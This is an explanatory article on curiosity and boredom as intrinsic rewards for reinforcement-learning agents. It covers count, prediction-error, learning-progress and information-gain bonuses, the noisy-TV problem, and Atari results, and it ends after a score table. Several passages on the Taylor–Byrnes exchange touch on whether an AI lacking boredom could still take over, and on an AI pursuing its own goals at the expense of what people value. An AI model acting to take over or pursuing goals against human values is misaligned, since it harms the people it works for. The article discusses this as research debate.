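# Curiosity and boredom as temporary drives for learning in artificial agents

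## What are curiosity and boredom in a learning machine, and why call them scaffolding?

In research on artificial agents, curiosity and boredom are mechanisms that steer a program toward experience it can learn from. Curiosity drives the program toward what is new, surprising or learnable. Boredom lowers the value of what the program has already learned, or pushes the program to leave it. Researchers have built versions of both since at least 1991, usually by adding points to the score that the program learns to increase. They borrowed the names from psychology, but the mechanisms work the same whether or not anything in the machine resembles the feelings.

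Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), has proposed that curiosity and boredom belong in an AI's "childhood" and should then fade, because a capable agent will learn to manage its own exploration. Most of the proposal's terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that has produced most of the work on artificial curiosity.

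### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is improvement by trial and error. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, traces its simplest algorithms to psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1911 "Law of Effect", which holds that a satisfactory outcome strengthens the tendency to repeat the action that preceded it. The learner is called the agent. At each time step, it senses the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then changes, and a component Barto calls the critic returns a number, the reward. The reward doesn't show which action would have been better. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and during training the agent adjusts this policy over many trials to collect more reward.

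"More" here refers to the future as a whole. The agent tries to increase its expected return, which is usually a sum in which later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount) is a number between 0 and 1. An agent with a high γ will give up a small reward now for a larger one later, provided it knows that the larger one exists.

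That proviso causes a lot of trouble. Suppose an agent starts in a corridor with 1 point one step to its left and 10 points five steps to its right. Each attempt ends when it reaches either prize, and γ is 0.9. From the start, the right-hand prize is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, so the best policy is to walk right. But an agent that begins by wandering at random will probably reach the left-hand prize first. Its estimate for going left then rises while its estimate for going right stays at zero, and if it only repeats actions that have earned points, it will always go left. A common remedy is to make a small share of the actions random. But if one action in ten is a coin toss between left and right and the agent otherwise heads left, it will reach the 10 points on roughly one attempt in three million.

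Exploitation is repeating what has worked, and exploration is trying something else in case it is better. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, a psychology paper, describes the choice between them as one that every adaptive organism faces. An agent that only exploits gets stuck at the left end of the corridor, and one that only explores never stops to collect the rewards it has found. An early discovery can be used for longer than a late one, so in a fixed task with a known end there is good reason to explore less as time goes on. That reason is much weaker in a world that keeps changing, or in work with no natural end.

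### Paying an agent to find things out

Instead of relying on random actions, a designer can pay the agent for exploring. The score for the task itself is the extrinsic reward. To it the designer adds an intrinsic reward, also called an exploration bonus, which a program computes from the agent's own experience:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets how much the bonus counts. In the corridor, a small bonus for each unfamiliar square would pay the agent at every step to the right, long before it had met the 10 points. If the bonus for a square shrinks with each visit, the agent has a simple form of boredom as well. (Real systems measure novelty in many other ways, some of them by how badly the agent predicted what it would see.)

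Barto argues that these rewards can be called intrinsic even though they reach the agent from outside, because the "agent" of the theory is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward. The critic is outside that part but inside the animal's nervous system, and it can reward a discovery as readily as a meal. The learning process treats both kinds of reward the same way. Barto credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with stating succinctly in 1991 that the mechanism for ordinary goal-directed learning also serves for curiosity and boredom, so no separate one is needed.

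*Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), describes a simulated robot that hears a spoken command. The robot receives an external reward for carrying out the command and an internal reward for curiosity. One part of its training favours keeping its current picture of the world accurate and intact, while the curiosity reward favours actions that force it to revise that picture.

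Byrnes's proposal amounts to letting β fall to zero, which would not immediately change how a simple artificial agent behaves. The bonus acts only through training, so the agent's policy shifts only as further training rewards different things. Habits of exploration that the bonus built up can therefore outlast it, for a while or for good, depending on whether they also earn extrinsic reward. Hunger, by contrast, acted directly on behaviour in a 1971 experiment that Barto describes. Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food and then tested them when they were no longer hungry. They ran slower at once, before experience could have taught them that the food was now worth less to them.

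### Behaviour, drive and value

Three things go by the name of curiosity in this literature, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together.

A tenant reads a housing statute because her landlord has kept her deposit. Her behaviour is exploratory, because she is seeking information, but no drive rewards her for it. The statute bores her, and curiosity would lead her to read almost anything else, but she keeps going because she wants her money back. That evening she stays up past midnight with a detective novel to find out who did it, although she has to be up at six. Here a drive rewards her for reading, whether or not the reading serves any purpose she has. Her neighbour has spent months reading parish ledgers to learn what became of a vanished village. He finds the ledgers tedious and has no use for the answer, but he wants to know it, even on days when the drive is absent.

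The tenant is engaged in instrumental exploration, which means seeking information as a means to something else. The neighbour has a terminal value, something wanted for its own sake. An observer across the room would see no difference in how they read.

An observer cannot infer a drive from exploratory behaviour. A comment under *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* gives a machine example. An agent trained across many varied simulations may learn to gather information exactly when doing so improves its results. A naive observer could mistake this for a curiosity drive, but the agent would place no intrinsic value on information. It would skip investigations the observer expected when they would not improve its results.

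It is also uncertain whether a drive will become a terminal value. A drive is a feature of the reward, and a terminal value is something the trained agent ends up wanting. Rewarding an agent for novelty may well make it want novelty, but an agent can also come to want novelty without that reward. Barto describes secondary reinforcers, stimuli that become rewarding through repeated pairing with something already rewarding. Exploration that often leads to reward might become rewarding in itself this way. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* allows for both routes in living things. Information-seeking may have acquired its own value through evolution or through an individual's development, and activities that yield no information may likewise have become unpleasant.

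Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped much of the AI alignment debate, argues that boredom is a matter of value. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* grants that evolution may have given humans a taste for novelty so that they would explore as well as exploit, but humans now explore for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex with birth control. He argues that any rational agent faces the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, but an ideal agent could handle it without getting bored. Human boredom is also selective. The summary that MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* attached to the January 2009 essay points out that people do not want to tire of breathing or thinking, but do want to tire of replaying one level of a video game, even if the shade of its pixels changes.

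### The exchange between Taylor and Byrnes

The proposal that boredom should fade came up in an argument over Yudkowsky's use of boredom as an example of a human value. Jessica Taylor's *A case for AI alignment being difficult* (2023) sets out a model of the alignment problem drawn mainly from Yudkowsky. Taylor thought boredom was a poor example because it is "fairly high level" and instrumental to other values, and she preferred pain avoidance.

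In the comments, Byrnes asked what "instrumental" could mean here. From the standpoint of evolution, everything humans care about is instrumental, including friendship, because it all helped pass on genes. But within one person's lifetime, he argued, boredom is unpleasant in itself and not a means to anything. He saw it as a negative term in the brain's reward function and part of the same system as curiosity.

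Taylor replied that getting bored is useful within a lifetime too. Boredom leads people to find things worth doing, which can earn them money, show others what they can do, or bring them friends. Curiosity is probably part innate and part learned. She concluded that an AI that never got bored, but otherwise resembled a human, would be ineffective at open-ended work, so she does not worry that it would take over.

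Byrnes disputed both halves of this claim. On usefulness, he argued that a drive can be useful to its owner without the owner having acquired it for that reason. Fear of heights keeps people alive, for example, but people would have it even if they grew up somewhere it did them no good. On effectiveness, he held more or less the opposite view. He said that someone who wanted to build a humanlike AI and maximise its capabilities, "leaving aside alignment", would give it innate boredom during childhood and then make the drive "gradually fade to zero over time". By then the AI would have learned metacognitive strategies that do what boredom does, but more flexibly and with more sophistication. He had been making the same point elsewhere about curiosity, which he regards as boredom's counterpart.

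A metacognitive strategy is a way of managing one's own thinking. A programmer uses one when she notices that two hours of debugging have turned up nothing and decides to ask a colleague. Boredom might also have made her stop, but perhaps after only twenty minutes, or just before she found the answer. An artificial agent with learned metacognitive control would be skilled at judging what it knows and deciding what to try, practise or drop.

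Taylor conceded much of this in her next reply. She wrote that even fears that look innate seem to be partly learned. She had heard that children do not start out afraid of snakes but easily pick up the fear from other people, which does not happen with flowers. Mountain climbers, she added, must work out which heights are dangerous mostly by reasoning about mechanics. She argued that instincts like curiosity help more at the beginning of life, and that an agent can later learn the same things as instrumental goals. If an AI came to rely on metacognitive strategies in place of innate curiosity, she thought this was "not obviously a big problem from a human values perspective", but she said the matter was unclear.

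Byrnes's closing speculation about snakes complicates the choice between innate and learned motives. He believes that the human brainstem has a built-in detector for slithering and scuttling shapes, which turns the head, seizes attention and speeds the heart. These reactions are not fear, but a person in that state learns fear very easily, and many adults come to suppress the reaction routinely. If so, an innate mechanism can set up the conditions for learning a motive, rather than supply the finished motive, and later come under the control of what the person has learned.

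The two ended up closer than Byrnes's word "opposite" suggests. Both expect the innate drive to matter most early on and learning to take over part of its role. They still differ over Taylor's initial reassurance that an AI without boredom would be too ineffective to be dangerous. If Byrnes is right, the most capable AI of this kind would have outgrown boredom, so a lack of boredom would not show that the system was safe.

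### Scaffolding, and what the thesis claims

Scaffolding is support that helps a learner early and is removed once the learner can do without it. Curiosity fits the first part of this description well. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes evolution as having built a scaffold of intermediate rewards, because survival and reproduction come far too late to teach a young animal anything. Play and exploration feel rewarding even though they have no immediate use, and they build skills that matter later. Byrnes's *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* includes an innate drive for curiosity, but not kindness to one's friends, among the things that are plausibly essential for general intelligence.

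The human case, however, gives little support for taking the scaffold down. Adults still get bored, and Yudkowsky counts their appetite for novelty among their most basic values. Perhaps evolution had no easy way to remove the drive, or perhaps adults still need it. Human adults are not an example of what Byrnes proposes, but they do not refute it, because his proposal is about what an engineer could do.

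Taken apart, the thesis contains five claims:

1. A drive toward novelty, or away from the familiar, helps an agent early in training.
2. The drive should fade as training goes on.
3. Learned metacognitive control can take over the drive's work.
4. The learned control is at least as flexible as the drive it replaces.
5. The replacement is no worse for human values.

Some of these claims could hold without the others. It might be right for a drive to fade in a small game just because the agent has seen everything there, without any metacognition. An agent might also learn excellent control of its own exploration and still do better if it keeps a little of the drive. The claim about human values also has a different origin from the rest. Byrnes's comment set alignment aside, and Taylor raised the question of values in her answer.

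Whether a drive helps early is mainly an engineering question, which can be tested by training two agents that differ only in the bonus and comparing their extrinsic reward. This comparison can't show whether the replacement is worse for human values, which depends on what those values are and what goals the agent ends up with. If boredom merely serves other human values, as Taylor holds, an AI that explores well without it may lack nothing that matters. Yudkowsky holds that novelty is itself one of the things people want from the future. In that case, an AI could explore well, find the option that best meets its own goals, and repeat it forever, leaving out the novelty people want.

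## How are curiosity and boredom built into an agent?

A curious agent learns from the sum of its extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, with β as the weight on the intrinsic part:

r = r_ext + β·r_int

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses this formula for a family of methods that differ mainly in how they define r_int. The definition determines what the agent seeks out, and some definitions that work well in a predictable world fail badly in one with randomness.

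### What the bonus can measure

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a state before:

r_int = 1/√N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s, so the reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The program only has to count visits. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* but left out count-based rewards, which would have spread the agent's attention evenly over everything in their test. A count-based reward reflects novelty, and it falls just as fast whether or not the agent has learned anything.

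A prediction-error bonus needs a world model. Write f(s, a) for the model's prediction of what follows action a in state s, and s′ for what actually follows:

r_int = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

The double bars mean that the program squares the prediction error for each part of the observation and adds the squares. If the model gives probabilities, designers often use surprisal instead, −log p(s′ | s, a). With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a one-in-a-hundred event has about 6.6 bits. Hou and colleagues list several related modern bonuses. One measures the error only on features of the scene that the agent can affect. Random network distillation trains one network to imitate the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed, and rewards the agent for the mismatch, which is large on unfamiliar input. Another method trains several world models and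 rewards the agent according to how much their predictions differ.

A learning-progress bonus uses the error twice, before and after the world model trains on the event, and pays for the drop:

r_int = error before − error after

An event that the model mispredicts, and goes on mispredicting after training, pays nothing.

Bayesian information gain measures a change in belief. Let θ stand for the facts about the world that the agent doesn't know, p(θ) for the probabilities it gives them before an observation, and p(θ | s′) for the probabilities afterwards:

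r_int = Σ p(θ | s′) · log [ p(θ | s′) / p(θ) ]

The sum runs over every possible θ. The result is zero if the observation doesn't change the agent's beliefs, and it grows as they change more. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. Tails proves that the coin is fair, for a gain of 1 bit. Heads only raises the probability of two heads from 1/2 to 2/3, for a gain of about 0.08 bits. Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, each flip is still unpredictable, but the gain is zero.

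Linke and colleagues prove that for a learner that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, the average of this quantity over the possible outcomes equals the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown facts. Mutual information is the standard measure of how much an experiment can teach. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, therefore treat information gain as the ideal and judge other bonuses by how close they come to it. In a rich environment, though, nobody can compute the sum over θ, because that would require listing every possible world and keeping a probability for each.

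Empowerment, a different kind of intrinsic reward, measures how much influence the agent's actions have over its future observations. An agent that maximises it favours positions from which it can reach many different outcomes, so it may prefer the middle of a room to a corner even when it has nothing left to learn about either.

### Schmidhuber's two systems

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defines curiosity as the desire to improve a world model. Earlier controllers had mostly trained their world models on random actions. This wasted time on parts of the world that the model already predicted well or where it was unlikely to improve. The paper describes two remedies, one that Schmidhuber had already built and a new one that corrects the first one's main fault.

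In the earlier system, the controller chooses an action, the world model predicts what the agent will sense next, and the program rewards the controller for the error in that prediction. The controller therefore learns sequences of actions that lead to bad predictions. But the world model trains on the same events, so its predictions of them usually improve. The reward then falls, and training begins to discourage the actions it had encouraged. In Schmidhuber's description, the controller gets "bored" with these situations and turns to parts of the environment that the model still can't predict. The word describes how the controller behaves once the reward has fallen, since no component of the program represents boredom.

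In a later survey, *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) called it optimistic to assume, as this design does, that the predictor will improve wherever its error is high. Some errors come from chance and will never go away. Others come from patterns too complicated for the model, at least for now, and an agent rewarded for error has no way to detect that it would do better to start with something easier.

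The new system adds a confidence module, a network that learns to estimate how wrong the world model will be in a given situation. At each time step:

1. The controller proposes an action. Usually the program carries it out, but sometimes it takes a random action instead.
2. The world model predicts the outcome, the program observes the real one, and the world model trains on the difference.
3. The confidence module estimates the world model's error, trains on the error that has just occurred, and then estimates again for the same situation. The first estimate minus the second is the intrinsic reward.
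4. The program adds the extrinsic reward, if there is any, and updates a running estimate of the long-run reward for that action in that state. The updating rule is Q-learning, a standard method that was then two years old.
5. The controller trains toward whichever action has the highest estimate.

In the notation above, β is 1 and r_int is the change in the model's assumed reliability. The change can be negative, so the agent loses reward where its predictions seem to be getting worse. The controller tries to maximize the discounted sum of all future changes, so it can learn to pass through places where it learns nothing to reach one where it will learn something.

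Schmidhuber tested the system in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, whose reactions to the agent were partly random and partly fixed. The world model had to predict these reactions, but Schmidhuber scored it only on the fixed ones because the random ones were unpredictable. The model's error fell up to 10 times faster with curious exploration than with random search. The curious agent soon found the states where the model could still improve and concentrated on them, while random search kept returning to states where no further improvement was possible.

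This experiment tested modelling in one small world. The agent had no separate task, and the experiment compared the new system with random search, not with the earlier system that rewarded error. The result supports the claim that a curiosity bonus can speed up the learning of a world model, but it does not show whether a better model then earns more extrinsic reward.

In the 2008 survey, Schmidhuber also argues that designers should build curiosity in so that the agent doesn't have to discover it. A learner with unlimited computing power would find out for itself when exploring is useful, but real learners have limited computing power and may rarely meet an extrinsic reward. Schmidhuber assumes that a better grasp of the past can only help with future tasks, and he acknowledges that this ignores the possibility that curiosity could harm the agent. His argument is mainly about the start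 of learning, so someone who accepts it could still agree with Byrnes that the drive should be removed later.

### The coin and the corridor

A numerical example shows the difference between the two systems. An agent can visit either a screen that displays the result of a coin flip or a corridor that its model can learn. The best forecast for the coin is halfway between heads and tails, so the model's error at the screen is 0.5 on every visit. In the corridor, its errors are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive visits.

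An agent rewarded for prediction error starts in the corridor, where its first visit earns 0.8. The second earns only 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would get from the coin on the screen, so it leaves for the screen. It never returns, because each further visit to the corridor would earn even less, while the coin's reward stays at 0.5.

An agent rewarded for progress gets a bonus of 0.4 in the corridor for the first fall in error, then 0.2, then 0.1. It never gets a bonus at the coin, because the error there doesn't fall. Once the agent has learned all it can from the corridor, the bonus is roughly zero in both places, even though no one has lowered β. The agent then chooses where to go based on the extrinsic reward.

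The corridor's progress rewards add up to 0.7, the difference between the first error and the last. If a place doesn't change, its total progress reward can't exceed its initial error, however long the agent stays. The coin gives the error-seeker a reward of 0.5 per visit without limit. Changing β doesn't help the error-seeker choose between the coin and the corridor. A smaller β makes both rewards matter less relative to the task, but the coin's reward is still larger than that of the half-learned corridor.

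Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows only static. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of experience and shrinks with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world or in the agent's sensors and does not. A prediction-error bonus rewards both equally, so an agent that seeks it will drift toward whatever is most random. Counting visits only partly solves the problem. A count-based agent would divide its time evenly between the coin and the corridor, but if the screen showed static instead of two familiar pictures, every image would be new and the bonus would never shrink.

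The television may already be on, or the agent may be able to switch it on. Hou and colleagues found that, in a simulated maze, the performance of rival methods dropped most in the second case, where one of the agent's actions replaced its view with a random photograph.

Hou and colleagues' method is a modern version of a progress reward, and it resembles Schmidhuber's confidence module. One network predicts the next image. Another learns to predict how large an error the first network would have made before its latest round of training. The reward is this predicted old error minus the first network's actual current error. The method doesn't compare the first network directly with a saved copy of its older version because, as Hou and colleagues prove, the result can be negative even when the agent has learned something.

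In one of their tests, an image of a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same 0, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. With the progress reward, the bonus for both sequences reached zero after about 150 training steps. A method that estimates the noise and subtracts it from the prediction error took about 400 steps, and for part of that time it gave the random sequence a larger bonus. A bonus based on how much an image differs from earlier ones stayed larger for the random sequence throughout. But the progress reward's resistance to noise came with less exploration when nothing was random. In a task with a simulated car in a valley, the agent with the progress reward covered 76.5% of the possible states, while an agent rewarded for prediction error on the features it could affect covered 90.9%. After Hou and colleagues added an action that produced random readings, coverage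 fell to 67.0% and 12.8%, respectively.

Progress is also a poor guide to things that keep changing. Linke and colleagues built a test in which an agent had to track four quantities. Two varied randomly around a fixed average, one stayed constant and one drifted slowly. The agent needs to check the drifting quantity regularly, but its error there never falls permanently because the quantity keeps changing, so rewards based on improvement can undervalue these checks.

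Linke and colleagues got more reliable behaviour by rewarding the agent for how much it learned, measured by how far the predictor's weights moved. This works only if the predictor stops reacting to noise. A predictor that moves a tenth of the way toward each new result will keep shifting by about 0.05 after every coin flip, so an agent rewarded for those shifts will keep watching the coin. The researchers therefore used predictors that take smaller steps when their errors keep changing sign, as errors about a coin do. They concluded that a simple reward is enough if the learner can detect when it has stopped making progress, which moves part of the problem from the drive to the learner. They tested about 50,000 combinations of reward and settings, running each 200 times, but only in a world with one state.

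### Is boredom only curiosity running out?

In Schmidhuber's systems, an agent is bored when its curiosity reward has run out. Byrnes, in his exchange with Taylor, described boredom as an unpleasant state and a negative term in the brain's reward function. The two versions often produce the same behavior. Suppose the reward per step is 0.4 in a new room and 0 in a stale one, or 0 in the new room and −0.4 in the stale one. An agent that must always be in one of the rooms will make the same choices either way, because only the difference between the rewards matters. But if an agent shut in the stale room can end the episode without penalty, it has a reason to do so when the reward there is −0.4, and none when it is 0.

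Psychologists have wondered whether curiosity and boredom are one motive or two. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) traces the question to Daniel Berlyne, who in the 1960s distinguished exploring to learn something specific from exploring to relieve boredom. He suspected that the second had little to do with curiosity. Specific curiosity seeks a particular answer and stops when the person gets it, whereas almost any change relieves boredom.

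*Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* reports a similar result in humans. People repeatedly chose between two options accompanied by more or less monotonous stimuli. They came to avoid the more monotonous option, and this bias correlated with how bored they said they were. The effect was specific to boredom and did not appear to come from curiosity. The best predictor of their choices was the entropy, a measure of variety, of the stimuli each person had experienced. Random static also has high entropy, so an agent built to avoid monotony in this sense might choose to watch the noisy television that a progress-seeking agent ignores.

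Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, used a separate model for boredom. They took the idea from appetite experiments, in which animals value a food less after eating their fill of it. They suggest that knowledge can lose value in the same way.

Their agent makes two predictions about what will happen next. A forward model, P(s′ | s, a), predicts the outcome from the current state and the action. A "meta-model", Q(s′ | s), predicts it from the state alone, without the action. Yu and colleagues picture a child throwing a ball for a dog. The dog can't tell which throw is coming, but it gradually learns where the child's throws tend to land. Boredom is the training of the meta-model, which shrinks the gap

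D = KL[ P(s′ | s, a) ‖ Q(s′ | s) ]

KL measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, as it did in the formula for information gain. D is large when an action leads to an outcome that the meta-model considered unlikely, and close to zero when the outcome is typical of the agent's habits. The intrinsic reward is D before a round of training minus D after it. The agent is therefore rewarded while it is getting bored, and once the dog expects a throw, that throw brings no reward. Yu and colleagues argue that without the meta-model, an agent seeking informative outcomes would settle on a few and repeat them obsessively.

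The reward still comes from a kind of learning progress, but in a different model. Schmidhuber's confidence module tracks how well the agent can predict the effects of its actions, while the meta-model tracks how well someone who knew only the agent's habits could predict what it will bring about. The agent can therefore still earn a reward for an action whose effects it already knows perfectly, provided it seldom takes that action.

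Yu and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated square landscape, where one point pulled the agent in and others pushed it away. There was no extrinsic reward or randomness. Each agent gathered experience for 30,000 steps, and its forward model then trained on that experience for another 30,000. The researchers then measured the model's error on data sampled evenly from the whole landscape. To find out which parts of the design mattered, they removed parts one after another and ran each version 128 times.

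| Agent | Source of its reward | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent with meta-model | Progress of the meta-model | 1.24% |
| Without meta-model | Progress of the forward model | 1.29% |
| Also without long-term value estimates | Random draws from the full agent's recorded rewards for the same time step | 1.30% |
| The same reduced agent | Random numbers with an average of zero | 1.63% |
| Random walk | None | 22.1% |

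A forward model that trained directly on evenly sampled data, with no exploring to do, reached 0.84%.

The full agent's lead over ordinary learning progress is statistically clear, but it is only a twentieth of a percentage point. An agent whose rewards had no connection to what it was doing at the time finished almost level with the agent that followed its own learning progress. Even purely random rewards brought the error down from 22% to under 2%. Much of the advantage over a random walk must have come from having a policy that rewards could change, since an agent moving at random in this landscape fell toward the point of attraction and stayed there. The experiment shows that a separate boredom model can work, but that it adds very little in this setting. Nothing in the landscape was random, so the experiment can't show how the model would cope with a noisy television.

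Yu and colleagues mention that an agent could also stop and save energy when its actions no longer bring it anything new. This is closer to the 2013 theory of Robert Kurzban and colleagues, in which boredom signals that time would be better spent elsewhere. A person can do only a few things at once, so every task has an opportunity cost, the value of whatever the person could be doing instead. According to the summary in *Inattention over time-on-task*, the value of persisting with a task generally falls with time while the value of the alternatives rises, and boredom is the feeling of this rising opportunity cost. Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, likewise see boredom as a cue to pursue another goal. They think it can drive people toward new experiences, even ones that are likely to be unpleasant.

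Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, turned the theory into reinforcement learning. They assign separate signals to boredom and mental fatigue. Boredom tracks the value of exploring the outside world, and fatigue tracks the value of pausing to work through what one already knows. For boredom, they give each action a value with two parts:

Q_VOI(s, a) = Q(s, a) + VOI(s, a)

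Q is the reward that the agent expects from the action on its present knowledge. VOI, the value of information, is what the agent can expect to gain later because the action taught it something. An exact calculation of VOI is out of reach in all but a few special cases, so Agrawal and colleagues use a well-known approximation for repeated choices between options:

VOI = √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the number of choices so far and nᵢ is the number of times the agent has chosen option i. After 100 choices, 90 for task A and 10 for task B, A's bonus is 0.32 and B's is 0.96. After another 100 choices, all for A, A's bonus has dropped to 0.24. B's has risen to 1.03, although nothing about B has changed. If this goes on, B's bonus will in time outweigh any fixed advantage that A has in expected reward. Agents in the model end up moving back and forth between tasks.

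On the opportunity-cost account, boredom can grow even when the current task is as rewarding as ever, because it depends on what the agent has been neglecting. In the simplest version of Schmidhuber's system, by contrast, the estimate for a neglected place doesn't change until the agent goes back. Agrawal's agent explores in order to collect more reward later, and the count formula is a rough substitute for a calculation it can't carry out. If boredom is such an approximation, a more capable agent could replace it with a better estimate and lose nothing, much as Byrnes expects.

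### Measuring information gain with a sequence model

Good curiosity bonuses take a lot of computation, because to measure learning progress, a program normally has to retrain its world model on each new observation and see how much the observation helped. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models, could be used to measure learning progress with less computation. Such models can learn in context, meaning that their predictions adjust immediately to a series of observations given as input, with no change to their weights. A program could then compare the model's predictions with and without a particular observation, and reward the policy for the difference.

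Their first result puts the noisy-TV problem into an equation. For a model whose predictions follow Bayes' rule exactly,

average surprise = information gain + irreducible noise

The coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed shows how surprise differs from information gain. Before the first flip, the agent gives heads a probability of 3/4, and its average surprise is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.31 bits is information gain. The other 0.5 bits is noise, the average of 1 bit of randomness for a fair coin and none for a two-headed one. Once the agent has learned that the coin is fair, its average surprise rises to 1 bit per flip, all of it noise. An agent rewarded for surprise would therefore find the fair coin more attractive after it had nothing left to learn from it.

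For the second result, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no bonus of a certain kind equals the information gain on average in every environment. The proof covers every bonus that a program could compute from a finite number of the sequence model's predictions about the agent's actual history. The classic learning-progress bonus is not of this kind, because it depends on how well the model would predict an event that it has already seen. In a maze, computing it would mean returning the model to the last junction with its knowledge of what came next. In general, a model that only continues a history can't make such a prediction.

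One proposed curiosity bonus measures how much an observation improves the model's predictions of everything that follows, compared with predictions from the same history with that observation masked. This bonus can be computed, but it is biased. The position of a moving ball helps to predict its next position even for someone who knows the physics perfectly, and the bonus counts this help as learning.

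The bias disappears when the result of each trial depends on the action and the unknown facts but not on the previous result, as is often the case when scientists choose experiments. The forward-looking bonus then underestimates the information gain, but approaches it as the series of trials gets longer. Learning progress also becomes computable, because the program can use the model to predict a repeat of the same trial. Learning progress overestimates the information gain, so the true value lies between the two bonuses.

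Three experiments of this type support the theory. In one, a policy chose where to sample an unknown function on a surface where some tiles gave noisy readings. The policy trained on surprise preferred the noisy tiles. Its reward rose during training while its data became less useful, and it finished worse than random sampling. The policies trained on the other two bonuses preferred tiles without noisy readings, and did as well as one trained directly on the accuracy of the final result. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, surprise worked almost perfectly when the feedback was reliable. When one colour of peg garbled the feedback, surprise again did worse than chance, while the other two bonuses still worked well. The results were similar in a third environment, where the policy had to discover how potions transform stones.

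The method depends on the quality of the sequence model. Elmoznino and colleagues trained theirs on random actions in many environments of the same family, then froze it. As a policy gets better at collecting informative data, it will produce histories unlike those the model trained on, which they name as a primary way the method can fail. The method also runs in short episodes and calculates the reward at the end of each. Over one long life, which Byrnes's talk of an AI's "childhood" suggests, the history would become too long for the model's input, and the model would need occasional retraining to keep what it had learned.

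## Do these drives make agents more capable?

Schmidhuber's 1991 curious agent had no task beyond modelling its world. To test whether a drive makes an agent more capable, researchers need a task that is scored separately from the drive. Since 2013, many have used Atari 2600 games, in which the agent sees the screen, works the joystick and receives the game's points as extrinsic reward. Researchers add the drive's bonus during training but judge the agent only by its points.

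In many of these games, an agent that presses buttons at random soon scores points. Montezuma's Revenge is the best-known exception. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. A random agent picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves the room once every few million.

### Counting screens that never repeat

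An Atari screen rarely repeats exactly, so a plain count of past visits would nearly always be zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round this with a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. They compared the estimate just before the agent sees a screen (ρ) with the estimate just after (ρ′), and turned the rise into a "pseudo-count":

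N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the pseudo-count is about 1, as if the agent had been there once before. If the probability rises by only 1%, the pseudo-count is about 100. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), so it is about 0.05 in the first case and about 0.005 in the second. A new screen that closely resembles familiar ones gets only a small bonus.

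After 50 million frames, the agent with this bonus could find its way through 15 of the 24 rooms, while the agent without it left most of the level unexplored. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, at a time when most published agents scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues also trained a different learning algorithm on 60 games, with and without the bonus. Without it, the algorithm failed to beat random play by at least 50% on 15 games. With it, that number fell to 10. The bonus improved scores only slightly on the typical game, but by a large amount on at least a quarter of the games.

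The same paper connects pseudo-counts to information gain. For a suitable density model, the information a screen provides is never more than 1/√N̂, so a count bonus encourages at least as much exploration as an information bonus would. But the count bonus can be large even when a screen provides little information.

### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation measures novelty without a density model. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) give every screen to two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it turns each screen into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. They train the predictor network to produce the same list, using only screens the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared difference between the two lists, and it shrinks as the predictor trains on similar screens.

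The target network's output depends only on the current screen, so the predictor never has to predict a random event. Burda and colleagues compared the method with a version whose predictor had to forecast the target's output for the next screen, which does depend on chance. They also ran the same learning algorithm, PPO, with no bonus. Each run used up to 128 simultaneous copies of the game and nearly two billion frames.

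| Game | No bonus | Next-screen error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

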